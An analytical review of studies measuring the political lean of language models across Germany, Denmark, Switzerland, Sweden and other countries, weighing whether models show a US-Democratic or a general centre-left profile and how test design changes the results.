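The positions follow the seating order in the Bundestag: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, +0.5 for the CDU/CSU and +1 for the AfD. Exler and colleagues report the size of the score, θ, as a percentage, and all the models scored left of zero. The average was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. Newer Llama models were about 3 points further left than older ones of similar size.

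Both trends suggest that the lean is not a defect of small or outdated models. But each average comes from only a few models, and the largest were all from Meta's Llama family, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of Meta's training.

θ measures how far left a model is, but not which left it belongs to. The Greens count as the exact centre, so a model that gave them every seat would score zero. The averages from Dormuth and colleagues, with seats in proportion to agreement, give a θ of about 20% to the left even though the Greens are the nearest party. The seats themselves are more useful for this question. Exler and colleagues found that the models gave few to the right and spread the rest almost evenly over the other parties.

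The language of the questions made a modest difference to the average lean, which was 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Individual models shifted more, by 3.5 points on average, and not all in the same direction. Some of this shift reflects how often models gave neutral answers. Simplescaling S1, for example, gave 21 in German and none in English.

Kurtulus and Kruspe found a different language effect. Asking in German raised GPT-3.5's agreement with every party, from 58% to 84% for the Greens and from 11% to 26% for the AfD. This is more likely if definite answers replaced neutral ones, which rarely match any party under the study's stricter scoring, than if the model only switched between "agree" and "disagree". Such switches would raise agreement with some parties and lower it with others. In both studies, the left-wing parties stayed ahead in either language, so the result does not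 depend on translating the German questions into English.

### Denmark and other countries

Evidence from one country cannot establish a general pattern. Denmark is a better test than Germany of whether the lean is that of the US Democratic Party or of the centre-left in general, because Denmark's Social Democrats are restrictive on immigration.

In February and March 2026, a team led by Stephanie Brandl tested several widely used models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on questionnaires from 2022 and 2026 that Danish election candidates fill in so voters can compare views with them. The team placed the models' answers on an economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, all the models were at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social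 Democrats and The Alternative, a small green party.

This fits a centre-left profile but does not settle the question. The Alternative is far more open to immigration than the Social Democrats, so a respondent near both parties on the map could agree with either on that issue. A US Democrat moderately left on economics and liberal on immigration might be placed in much the same area. The models' answers on immigration alone would better distinguish a Democratic lean from a general centre-left one than their position on the map does.

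The pattern also appears in other countries, with reservations. In Sweden, the Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), but none of the gaps between parties was statistically significant. Chen (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compares models with Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses Switzerland's Smartvote and concludes that the bias depends on the instrument used to measure it.

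### Policy proposals, party names and candidates

Most of these tests make models choose from fixed answers, but an earlier study, Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* (October 2024), let them write freely. Rozado asked 24 models for EU policy recommendations on 20 topics, 30 times per topic, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the politics of the 14,400 resulting texts. More than 80% of the conversational models' texts contained left-leaning proposals, and a repeat for the United Kingdom gave much the same result.

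Some of the models' proposals would fit easily into a European centre-left manifesto. On housing, they often wrote about social housing and rent control. But Rozado's examples for the United Kingdom also include mandatory diversity training, quotas for underrepresented groups and pathways to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Pathways to citizenship are a regular topic in American immigration debates, and support for quotas fits the American reading better. Rozado chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such proposals were.

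Asking for policy recommendations may also exaggerate the lean. A reader of Rozado's article objected that people on the left write more recommendations for governments than people who want governments to do less. If so, even a model with no general preference for the left would produce left-wing text when asked for recommendations. The label "left-leaning" also covers everything from the SPD to Die Linke, so this study provides less evidence about the type of left than the Wahl-O-Mat studies do.

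Rozado also measured how positively the models wrote about politicians and parties, on a scale from −1 to +1. For national leaders who held office between 2000 and 2022 in Europe's 15 most populous countries, sentiment was only slightly higher for those on the left (+0.48) than for those on the right (+0.36). The gap was much wider for parties, at +0.71 for the left and +0.15 for the right. This may be partly because Rozado took the six largest parties in each country, which in several cases include the radical right, whereas most heads of government came from mainstream parties.

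Ratings of parties by name suggest the same explanation. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), by Michael Haman and Milan Školník, collected chatbots' ratings of parties across the EU before the 2024 European election. In Austria the Greens averaged 8.6, the Social Democrats 7.1, the conservative People's Party 7.0 and the radical-right Freedom Party 3.2. The People's Party did about as well as the Social Democrats when chatbots rated the parties by name, whereas Germany's CDU did far worse than the SPD when models answered policy questions. The two countries differ, but ratings by name may reflect a party's reputation as well as its policies, which would make them a poor guide to a model's own political leaning.

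Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, asked four models to vote for a left-wing or a right-wing candidate in ten countries, 100 times per country, swapping the order of the names half the time. Most of the clear results favoured the left. Each model chose the SPD's Olaf Scholz over the CDU's Friedrich Merz in 86 to 98 of its 100 trials.

Italy was the main exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted for Giorgia Meloni, the right-wing prime minister, 70 times and for Elly Schlein, leader of the centre-left Democratic Party, 21 times. Mistral Large split almost evenly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash voted for Schlein more than 70 times each.

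Incumbency may have influenced Claude's choices. Four of the contests included a sitting head of government when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024 (Scholz, Meloni, Pedro Sánchez in Spain and Marcel Ciolacu in Romania), and Claude chose all four. But it also favoured the left-wing candidate in the Dutch, Belgian, Czech and Swedish contests, where neither candidate was in office. The experiment shows the left lean in more countries, but it shares the weakness of the American studies, since each model had only two candidates to choose from. In several countries the right-wing candidate was a radical such as Marine Le Pen or Geert Wilders, whom many conservatives would also reject.

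### Telling one left-wing party from another

The Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire results are the strongest evidence for the cross-national reading, but they are much better evidence of a lean to the left of centre than of a lean towards any particular party. GPT-4o was nearest to Die Linke, DeepSeek V3 to the SPD and the small DeepSeek R1 to the Greens.

Most of those differences are very small. With 38 equally weighted statements, switching from full agreement to full disagreement on one changes a match by 100/38, or 2.6 points. The Greens' average lead over the SPD in the study by Dormuth and colleagues was 2.8 points, or about one statement. GPT-4o favoured Die Linke over the Greens by only 1.1 points, while its agreement with Die Linke had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the five runs. Kurtulus and Kruspe likewise describe the gaps between first and second place as a sign of "leaning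 rather than strong partisanship". The largest gap they found was 8 points, or about three statements.

The overlap between the parties limits how large such gaps can be. On any one statement, a respondent's distance from party P and distance from party Q can differ by no more than the distance between P and Q. Averaged over the questionnaire, this gives:

|match with P − match with Q| ≤ 100% − match between P and Q

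If the SPD and the Greens agreed with each other at 85%, for example, no respondent could be more than 15 points closer to one than to the other. On many Wahl-O-Mat statements, the left-of-centre parties take the same position. The SPD, the Greens and Die Linke all favour a general speed limit on motorways, so a respondent's answer to that statement affects all three scores equally. They differ on military aid for Ukraine, which Die Linke opposes and the other two support.

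A longer questionnaire doesn't necessarily separate the left-wing parties. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) combines 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from 11 elections. In part of the study, the researchers told models to answer as the leader of a party's group in parliament. In one set of six results, three showed a difference of less than 4 points between agreement with the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke. One of those three showed 67% agreement with the SPD, 68% with the Greens and 65% with Die Linke.

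The gap between the three left-wing parties and the rest is much more robust. In the averages from Dormuth and colleagues, Die Linke scored lowest of the three but was still 29 points above the CDU/CSU. That difference is equivalent to about eleven statements, so no plausible rewording of one or two would reverse it.

But Die Linke is a socialist party, not a centre-left one. If a model matches it about as well as it matches the SPD, the German evidence is equally compatible with a profile further left than centre-left. The Danish results better support the centre-left reading, because the models were near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, and the university did not name the Red-Green Alliance, Denmark's far-left party, among the parties near them.

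### Advice to voters is a different measure

A model's own answers poorly predict which parties it recommends. When Brandl's team asked chatbots to advise fictitious Danish voters based on real candidates' answers, the models recommended the Red-Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties, as a first choice. The Social Democrats, whose positions were close to the models' own answers, were not among the parties the university listed as over-recommended.

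The mismatch is larger in Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, told Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 real voters thought about taxes, immigration and climate policy and how much each issue mattered to them, then asked it to recommend a party. They compared its advice with a formula that uses experts' scores for the parties to pick the one closest to the voter on those issues. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters, but Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW.

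This doesn't contradict the Wahl-O-Mat results, because giving voting advice is a different task from answering the questionnaire. Advice depends on how accurately the model represents the parties' positions and how it weighs a voter's priorities, and errors in either can favour a party whose policies conflict with the model's own answers. A model with left-leaning questionnaire answers may therefore not give left-leaning voting advice.

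Forecasting is a separate task, and recent models give different answers on it. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, told five chatbots to act as economists and judge which of four possible German governments would do best on each of 37 indicators, such as growth, public debt and inequality. ChatGPT 5.5 chose a coalition of the CDU/CSU and SPD on 11 indicators, one that added the Greens on 15, and one of the SPD, Greens and Die Linke on 11. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same three coalitions on 6, 15 and 16 indicators respectively. SuperGrok 4.1 chose an AfD government on 24.

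The SPD belongs to every option except the AfD government, so these choices cannot show which centre or left party a chatbot favours. SuperGrok's result shows that a left-of-centre outcome is not inevitable. Grok 3 mini had been closest to the Greens on the Wahl-O-Mat, but the two tests differ too much for the contrast to prove a shift to the right.

### How would a Democrat answer?

None of these studies shows where American Democrats would land on the same questionnaire, so we cannot tell from the German results which of the two readings is right. If Democrats took the Wahl-O-Mat and showed close to 80% agreement with the Greens, the SPD and Die Linke, the models' scores would fit the American reading. If Democrats landed halfway between the SPD and the FDP, the same scores would be strong evidence against it.

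No published study appears to have made this comparison with real Democrats. Bill Wirtz tried an informal version in The American Conservative's *Energy Going Into German Elections*, filling in the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat as four types of American. Wirtz estimated that Biden voters would be closest to the SPD and that Americans further to the left would match Die Linke best, at 71%. Social conservatives matched the AfD at 88%. Chase, in *Comparing German and US political parties* for Deutsche Welle, likewise compares the SPD to the Clinton wing of the Democrats, but places the Democrats' more conservative faction with the CDU/CSU. Both comparisons are only impressions, but if they are roughly right, a model with a mainstream Democrat's views would also land near the SPD.

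Experts' scores are only a partial substitute. The scale built by de la Cerda and colleagues lets researchers compare the Democrats with the SPD on economics, but not predict how a Democrat would answer questions about asylum, Ukraine or nuclear power.

Asking a model to answer as a Democrat would be easy, but it would test the model's idea of a Democrat. The role-play results in *GermanPartiesQA* are a reason for caution, because the six models' agreement with the AfD never rose above 56%, even though the roles included the leaders of all the major parties.

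Answers to individual statements might distinguish the two readings better than the overall ranking does. The 2025 list includes compulsory public health insurance for everyone and a return to nuclear power. The SPD has long wanted a single public insurance system, whereas the Democrats built their main health reform around private insurance. The SPD also supported Germany's nuclear exit, while the Democrats' 2020 platform accepted nuclear power. If a model's answers matched the SPD's positions on such statements, its lean would be hard to describe as that of the Democratic Party.

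Kurtulus and Kruspe argue that the models' positions on abortion follow American debate more closely than they follow German parties or public opinion. This is some evidence against a general centre-left lean, but it rests on a single statement, and liberal views on abortion are also found in the German centre-left. In 2024, SPD and Green members of the Bundestag proposed legalising abortion in the first twelve weeks.

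A survey of Democrats could use many of the statements almost unchanged, including those on aid to Ukraine, arms for Israel and the top rate of income tax. Others, such as those on the German debt limit and student grants, would have to be replaced with an American equivalent or left out.

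## The case that models have no fixed party profile

A party label is partly a prediction of how someone will answer other political questions. Someone who matches the Social Democrats on one questionnaire should also be close to them on another, and should usually side with them when the same issues are put to a vote. According to the no-fixed-profile reading, language models don't meet this standard. They lean left on most questionnaires, but the party they match most closely changes with the questions, the answer options and even the way the match is calculated. A label such as "social democratic", based on one test, would then predict little about a model's results on other tests.

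The German results give this view only limited support. Three models each had a different nearest party, but all three parties were on the left. The Swiss results support it more strongly, because the same models landed near the left on one test and near the centre on another.

### Smartvote and two ways to find the nearest party

Switzerland's six large parties are, from left to right, the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the free-market liberal FDP and the national-conservative Swiss People's Party (SVP). In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler used two tests that allow language models to be compared with all six.

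Barmettler put the Smartvote questionnaire for the 2023 parliamentary election to 72 models in German, with Smartvote's arguments for and against each proposal, and kept the 66 models that answered enough of the questions. The benchmark was the answers of 184 elected members of parliament. Barmettler dropped eight of the 75 questions because they required respondents to allocate a budget, which didn't fit the method. The remaining 67 therefore lacked some of the fiscal questions on which left and right differ most.

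A "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Agreement with a party is then

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" to a question loses about 6 points if the member answered "yes" and 56 if the member answered "no".

On this score the best-known models agreed most with the SP and the Greens and least with the SVP. In 37 of the 66 models, agreement did not fall steadily from left to right, most often because the Green Liberals were the best match.

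Barmettler also mapped the members and the models using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the members' answers differ most. The two main directions captured 66.8% of the variation. All 66 models, from developers in five countries, fell in one small region to the left of parliament's average, but the models' average was nearest the Green Liberals and the Centre, not the SP.

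Both results can be true because the map leaves out a third of the variation. The full distance between a model and a party follows Pythagoras:

full distance² = distance on the map² + distance off the map²

Suppose a model is 3 units from the Green Liberals and 4 from the SP on the map, but 5 from the Green Liberals and 3 from the SP on the dimensions the map omits. The full squared distances are 9 + 25 = 34 to the Green Liberals and 16 + 9 = 25 to the SP, so the SP is nearer overall even though the Green Liberals are nearer on the map. Real models would be in this position if their answers matched the left's on questions that don't follow parliament's main divisions.

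The agreement table and the map also differ because they treat divided parties differently. The table averages over a party's members, so a party whose members disagree scores lower than a united one at the same distance from the model. The map uses party averages, so such disagreement doesn't count. Barmettler found that scoring models against party averages instead changed agreement by 3 to 8 points but didn't reverse the left-to-right pattern.

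The same answers can be labelled social democratic by one method and liberal or centrist by the other. Neither calculation is wrong, so the disagreement is good evidence that models have no fixed party profile. The margins were also narrow. In the eight models that later voted in the referendums, agreement with the SP was only 4 points higher than with the Centre.

### Forty-eight real referendums

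Swiss voters decide on individual laws and constitutional amendments several times a year, and the parties publish a recommendation on each. Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 proposals put to federal votes between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
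| Answer options | Four | Two |
| Information given | Proposal with arguments for and against | Short official summary (main version) |
| Benchmark | Members' answers | Party recommendations |
| Correlation between a party's place from left to right and its agreement with the models | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| SP against the Centre | SP ahead by 4 points | Centre ahead by 22 points |

Agreement with the SP fell by 37 points and with the Greens by 33, but with the FDP by only 6. Most models now agreed most with the Centre and the FDP. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, agreeing most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

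The correlation compares two rankings of the six parties, one from left to right and one by their agreement with the models. At −1, agreement falls with every step to the right. A rank correlation poorly describes agreement that peaks in the middle, so the figure of +0.34 doesn't mean that the models agreed more with parties on the right. A model that agreed most with the Centre, followed by the FDP, the Green Liberals, the SP, the Greens and the SVP, would score 0.03. None of the eight individual correlations was statistically significant.

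The change between the two tests was significant (p = 0.008). All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives the lowest p-value this statistical test can produce with eight models (2/2⁸). Because all eight voted on the same 48 proposals, the result does not show whether other referendums would produce the same shift.

A model's place on the Smartvote map also didn't predict whether it would side with the SP or the SVP in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25. Barmettler takes this as a sign that the two tests measure different things, but eight models are too few to show that. A true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55 would fit the data, and the models' Smartvote positions varied too little to be of much use as a predictor.

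### Do concrete trade-offs move models to the centre?

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote's questions concern principles, while referendums concern specific bills with costs. A vote from March 2026 shows how this could work. Voters rejected an initiative by the SP and the Greens for a public climate fund. The Green Liberals, a pro-climate party, also opposed it, according to GLP Schweiz's *Parolenspiegel* (2026), the party's record of its own recommendations. Someone can want stronger climate policy and still dislike one way of paying for it. A model that made such distinctions would agree with the left on a questionnaire but disagree with it on referendums like this one.

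The experiment offers little direct support for the idea that trade-offs make models cautious, though the idea is plausible. Smartvote's questions came with arguments for and against, while the main referendum test gave only a summary, so the models saw the opposing arguments on the test where they leaned left. Barmettler also ran versions of the referendum test with more background and with the full official booklet, which includes both sides' arguments. If trade-offs make models cautious, these versions should have made them more so. But each model gave the same answer across the three versions 81% to 96% of the time. The only clear change was in Grok 4.20, whose share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% with the full text.

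The answer scale is a less likely cause than it first appears. Still, reducing four options to two can reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower agreement. Smartvote squares the differences between answers, so one outright disagreement (100 against 0) counts as much as four mild ones (75 against 25), while in a yes-or-no vote every disagreement counts the same. A party with one outright disagreement would therefore rank below a party with two mild ones on Smartvote and above it in a referendum.

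In this case, though, the change of scale probably reduced the shift to the centre. Scoring by squared differences produces higher agreement with parties whose average positions are moderate. A model answering at random would average 84% agreement with a party whose average was 50 on every question, and 59% with a party that always took a firm side. In yes-or-no votes it would average 50% with both. Dropping the four-point scale should therefore have lowered agreement with the Centre more than with the SP, but the opposite happened. Repeating Smartvote with only "yes" and "no" as options would show what effect the scale had.

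### A preference for the status quo

Left parties recommend yes more often than the others, because they more often want change. A model reluctant to approve anything new would drift away from them whatever it thought of the proposals. If a model votes yes at rate y, a party recommends yes at rate p, and the two are unrelated, then

expected agreement = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, or 6%. If it voted yes at that rate without any political judgement, it would agree 33% of the time with a party that recommends yes on 70% of proposals and 59% of the time with one that recommends yes on 40%, a gap of 26 points.

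Grok's votes fit this pattern well. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Mistral Large, which voted yes on 8 of 48 proposals, rejected 78% of the first group and 88% of the second.

This explanation doesn't apply to the other six models. They voted yes on between 45% and 65% of the proposals, and at y = 0.5 the formula gives 50% agreement with every party. Yet their agreement also shifted away from the left, so they must have approved and rejected proposals in a pattern close to the Centre's.

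A model could do that by siding with the authorities. Some Swiss votes concern laws that parliament has already passed, while others are initiatives that citizens have launched against parliament or without it. From 1848 to 2024, voters accepted 123 of 210 optional referendums on such laws but only 26 of 234 initiatives, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office. A model that tended to accept the laws and reject the initiatives would often vote with the parties of the centre, which help to write the laws and oppose most initiatives. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with the government's recommendation on 89.1% of votes and with the Centre party's on 88.4%. Barmettler reads this as centrism rather than deference, but the two figures are too close to show which explanation is right.

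GPT-5.4 may also have reproduced results from its training data. Its votes matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 cases, and news coverage of most of these referendums existed before the model did. Barmettler accepts that this may inflate the match with the outcomes. It could also explain the match with particular parties, though Barmettler argues that it couldn't. A model that simply reproduced past results would agree most with whichever parties win most often, and parties in the centre of Swiss politics are usually on the winning side. The Green Liberals, for example, won five of the six votes in March and June 2026 that GLP Schweiz lists.

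Barmettler checked whether models had memorised vote outcomes by comparing their answers on votes held before and after each model's release. Cohere's Command A matched 80% of the earlier outcomes and 75% of the later ones, while Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each later figure is based on only eight votes, and we can't infer anything about GPT-5.4 from either model's results.

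### Caution, or a habit of saying no

It is unclear whether Grok's and Mistral's votes reflect a view about change at all. There is independent evidence that models favour leaving things as they are. In an experiment reported in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) and covered in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. But the same models also changed their advice depending on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice.

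In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied that second tendency with questions about legal texts. Given two named answers in English, GPT-4o chose the second 1,265 times out of 3,394. When Braun rephrased the questions so that "no" meant the second answer, GPT-4o answered "no" 2,145 times. Most of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" meant the opposite. In German, the language of the main referendum test, Braun found no consistent pattern. The small Llama model answered "no" more than twice as often, and GPT-4o did so less often. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

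Mistral's results suggest a habit of saying no more than a political preference. It voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. Llama voted yes on 54% in French and 94% in Italian. A preference for the status quo shouldn't depend on which official translation the model reads. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% and 94% of votes, so their closeness to the centre needs a different explanation. Asking whether the existing law should *stay* would separate caution from a habit of saying no, because a cautious model would answer yes.

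### Real proposals outside Switzerland

Chen had models vote for or against thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions, presented without supporting arguments, and the models agreed most with parties of the left. A yes-or-no choice on a real proposal is therefore not enough to produce the centrist Swiss result.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Chen's models were older and mostly much smaller. Their proposals also differ, because many motions express a view or urge a government to act, which makes them more like a Smartvote statement than a law that takes effect if voters approve it. The votes on US congressional bills that Aldahoul and colleagues studied look more like the Swiss case. Models that were clearly on the Democratic side in survey questions ended up between the parties on those votes too, although guessing would also have put them there.

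A study of the European Parliament, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models predicted the votes of left and centrist groups more accurately than those of other groups. The accuracy of these predictions can't show how the model itself would vote.

### Wording and forced choice in the Political Compass test

The idea that a model's political position depends on the test predates the Swiss study. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that had used the Political Compass on language models, and found that ten had pressed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. The researchers then gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Four of the models (three versions of GPT and the open model Zephyr) never picked one of the four answers, and a fifth, another version of GPT, picked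 one only once. Even the most compliant model picked one for only 76% of the statements. Most of the other replies gave arguments for both sides.

The wording of the question also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes, and a Mistral model from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. When the models wrote a short text instead of picking an option, they switched from agreeing to disagreeing on about a third of the statements, and never the other way round. But under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

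Those models date from 2023, and newer ones give steadier results. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic score was −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French, a shift of 4.8 points to the right. GPT-5.2's score shifted 1.7 points to the left. GPT-5.2's answers to reworded English statements also correlated more strongly with its original answers (0.95, against 0.81 for GPT-3.5).

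All 15 combinations of model and language were left of centre on economics, and 14 were on the libertarian side. The order of the models was much less stable. Four or five of the ten pairs swapped places when the language changed from English, though some of those pairs were almost level to begin with. A different political test produced different shifts between languages.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma and Qwen models in 300 set-ups each, varying the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options. For each statement, they recorded whether the model's most likely answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which would happen half the time by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50%. It was near the centre of the chart because its answers had no consistent direction, not because it was moderate.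 The largest scored 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones.

Telling the largest model to be a centrist cut its share of "strongly" answers on economic statements from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. An instruction can therefore move a model's coordinates towards the centre without changing the direction of most answers.

### How a stable direction can produce an unstable label

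A change in the nearest party is limited evidence that models have no fixed profile. As in Germany, the gaps between neighbouring parties are small, so the nearest party can change while most answers stay the same. On Smartvote, the models were significantly left of parliament in 9 of 13 policy areas, with no clear lean in the other four: security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and the media.

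A model's answers can therefore lean consistently in one direction on some issues without matching the same party in every test. They might favour emission cuts every time but reject a particular climate fund, and so agree with the Greens on a questionnaire but disagree with them in a referendum. The mostly consistent default stances that IssueBench found in models also fit this account.

Barmettler compared models with parties across all 48 referendums together, not issue by issue, so the results can't show whether a model that backed a policy on Smartvote rejected the same policy on the ballot. Matching each referendum with the closest Smartvote question would show whether the models changed their position on the issue or only opposed the specific bill.

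## Whether the nearest party changes when the same test is run in another country

Most of the studies described so far used a different test in each country. If a model is nearest to the Democrats in one study and to the Greens in another, the cause could be the parties, the statements, the scoring or the age of the models. Running one test on the same models in several countries rules out scoring and model age, so it is the best available way to choose between the American and cross-national readings.

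The choice of countries matters as much as the method, because in some, such as Germany and Britain, a US Democratic lean and a general centre-left lean would both put a model nearest the same party.

A test can differ between countries even when the prompt is the same. Ricciuti used the same wording for virtual elections in ten countries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to vote in 94 of its 100 French trials and in only one of its German ones. The candidates' politics also varied. The left's candidate in France was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, while in Germany it was the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz. Chen used one method in three parliaments, but each had its own motions.

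### ChatGPT in the role of partisans from three countries

An early study, *More human than human* by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), also kept the questions constant. The researchers gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass test 100 times, shuffling the order each time. They then had it answer as an average Democrat, an average Republican and a radical version of each. For Brazil, the roles were supporters of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the left-wing president, and of his right-wing rival Jair Bolsonaro, and for the United Kingdom, Labour and Conservative supporters.

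The researchers scored answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree) and averaged the 100 answers to each statement. They then fitted a line through the 62 pairs of averages:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × partisan's answer + error

In its standardised form, β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if they are exact opposites.

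| Role | Correlation with ChatGPT's default answers |
|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | −0.118 |
| Radical Republican | −0.859 |
| Lula supporter | 0.97 |
| Labour supporter | 0.98 |

The default answers therefore resembled those of the main left-of-centre side in all three countries. The correlations were more strongly negative for Bolsonaro and Conservative supporters than for the average Republican, whose correlation was not statistically significant.

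This is weaker evidence for the cross-national reading than it first appears, because the test compares ChatGPT's answers with its own portrayals of each country's partisans, not with answers from real Democrats, Brazilians or Britons. If ChatGPT portrays Labour supporters as holding the same views as Democrats, its answers will match both portrayals equally well, whatever actual Labour supporters believe.

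The coefficients suggest that something like this happened. If two sets of answers correlate with a third at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other must be at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

ChatGPT's default answers correlate at 0.957 with those it gave as a Democrat and at 0.98 with those it gave as a Labour supporter. If the same default answers were used for all three countries, the Democrat's and Labour supporter's answers must correlate with each other at 0.88 or higher, and the Democrat's and Lula supporter's at 0.86 or higher. ChatGPT would then have given its three left-of-centre partisans very similar opinions, and the test could hardly have shown that the default answers fitted one of them and not the others.

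A correlation is also a poor measure of how far left the answers are. A respondent with the same pattern of opinions as the Democrat, but much stronger ones, would still score close to 1. The radical Democrat's correlation was almost as high as the average Democrat's, so the method barely distinguishes moderate left views from more radical ones.

Motoki and colleagues defend the role-play by citing experiments in which language models reproduced the answers of various social groups. They also checked that the radical roles produced more extreme answers, and that the Democrat and Republican roles matched the default answers equally well on 62 non-political questions. These checks show that ChatGPT could tell the roles apart, but not that it portrayed them accurately. In the same study, when ChatGPT played a member of the military, its answers correlated more with those it gave as a Democrat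 than with those it gave as a Republican, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues read this as more evidence of Democratic bias, but it is also evidence that the roles are unreliable.

A model's picture of foreign parties can be wrong in other ways. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models fictitious voter profiles during Japan's February 2026 lower-house election. All five recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning policy views. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to the sources the models could access. A model asked to play a left-wing Japanese voter might draw on the same lopsided material.

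The American part of the 2023 result also met strong objections. According to Willison, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the researchers had tested an older GPT-3 model, not the one behind ChatGPT. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the 62 questions to GPT-4 for AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered only five directly, according to Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, which also quotes Narayanan's objection that reversing an order in the prompt turned the Democratic bias into a Republican one. Later studies have confirmed the left lean by other means, but the near-perfect correlations of 2023 are poor evidence of whether it is the Democratic Party's or that of the centre-left in general.

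### Six models before the Swedish election

Sweden allows a better test because its parties have published positions on many issues. Bastiaan Bruinsma and four colleagues, one of whom also led IssueBench, adapted that benchmark for the election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They took 97 propositions from three Swedish voting advice applications, such as "A wealth tax should be introduced", and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 propositions with 77 IssueBench writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and translated the tasks into Swedish. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version:

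107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model

Six models answered every prompt once between 30 July and 12 August 2026, giving 148,302 responses. About 1.3% were blank, mostly from DeepSeek. The party comparison uses only the neutral prompts and the 97 propositions on which all eight parliamentary parties had a position.

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as "only pro" (+2), "mostly pro" (+1), neutral (0), "mostly con" (−1) or "only con" (−2). A model's position on a proposition, b, is the average of these scores, leaving out refusals. A party's position, p, is −2, −1, +1 or +2, because the voting advice applications have no neutral option. The distance between a model and a party is

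D = average of |b − p| over the 97 propositions

The distance is 0 when two sets of positions are identical and 4 when they are completely opposed on every question. On introducing a third legal gender, for instance, Grok's average was −0.46. The Social Democrats' position was −2, a distance of 1.54, and the Liberals' was −1, a distance of 0.54.

| Distance to | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Large | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
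|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
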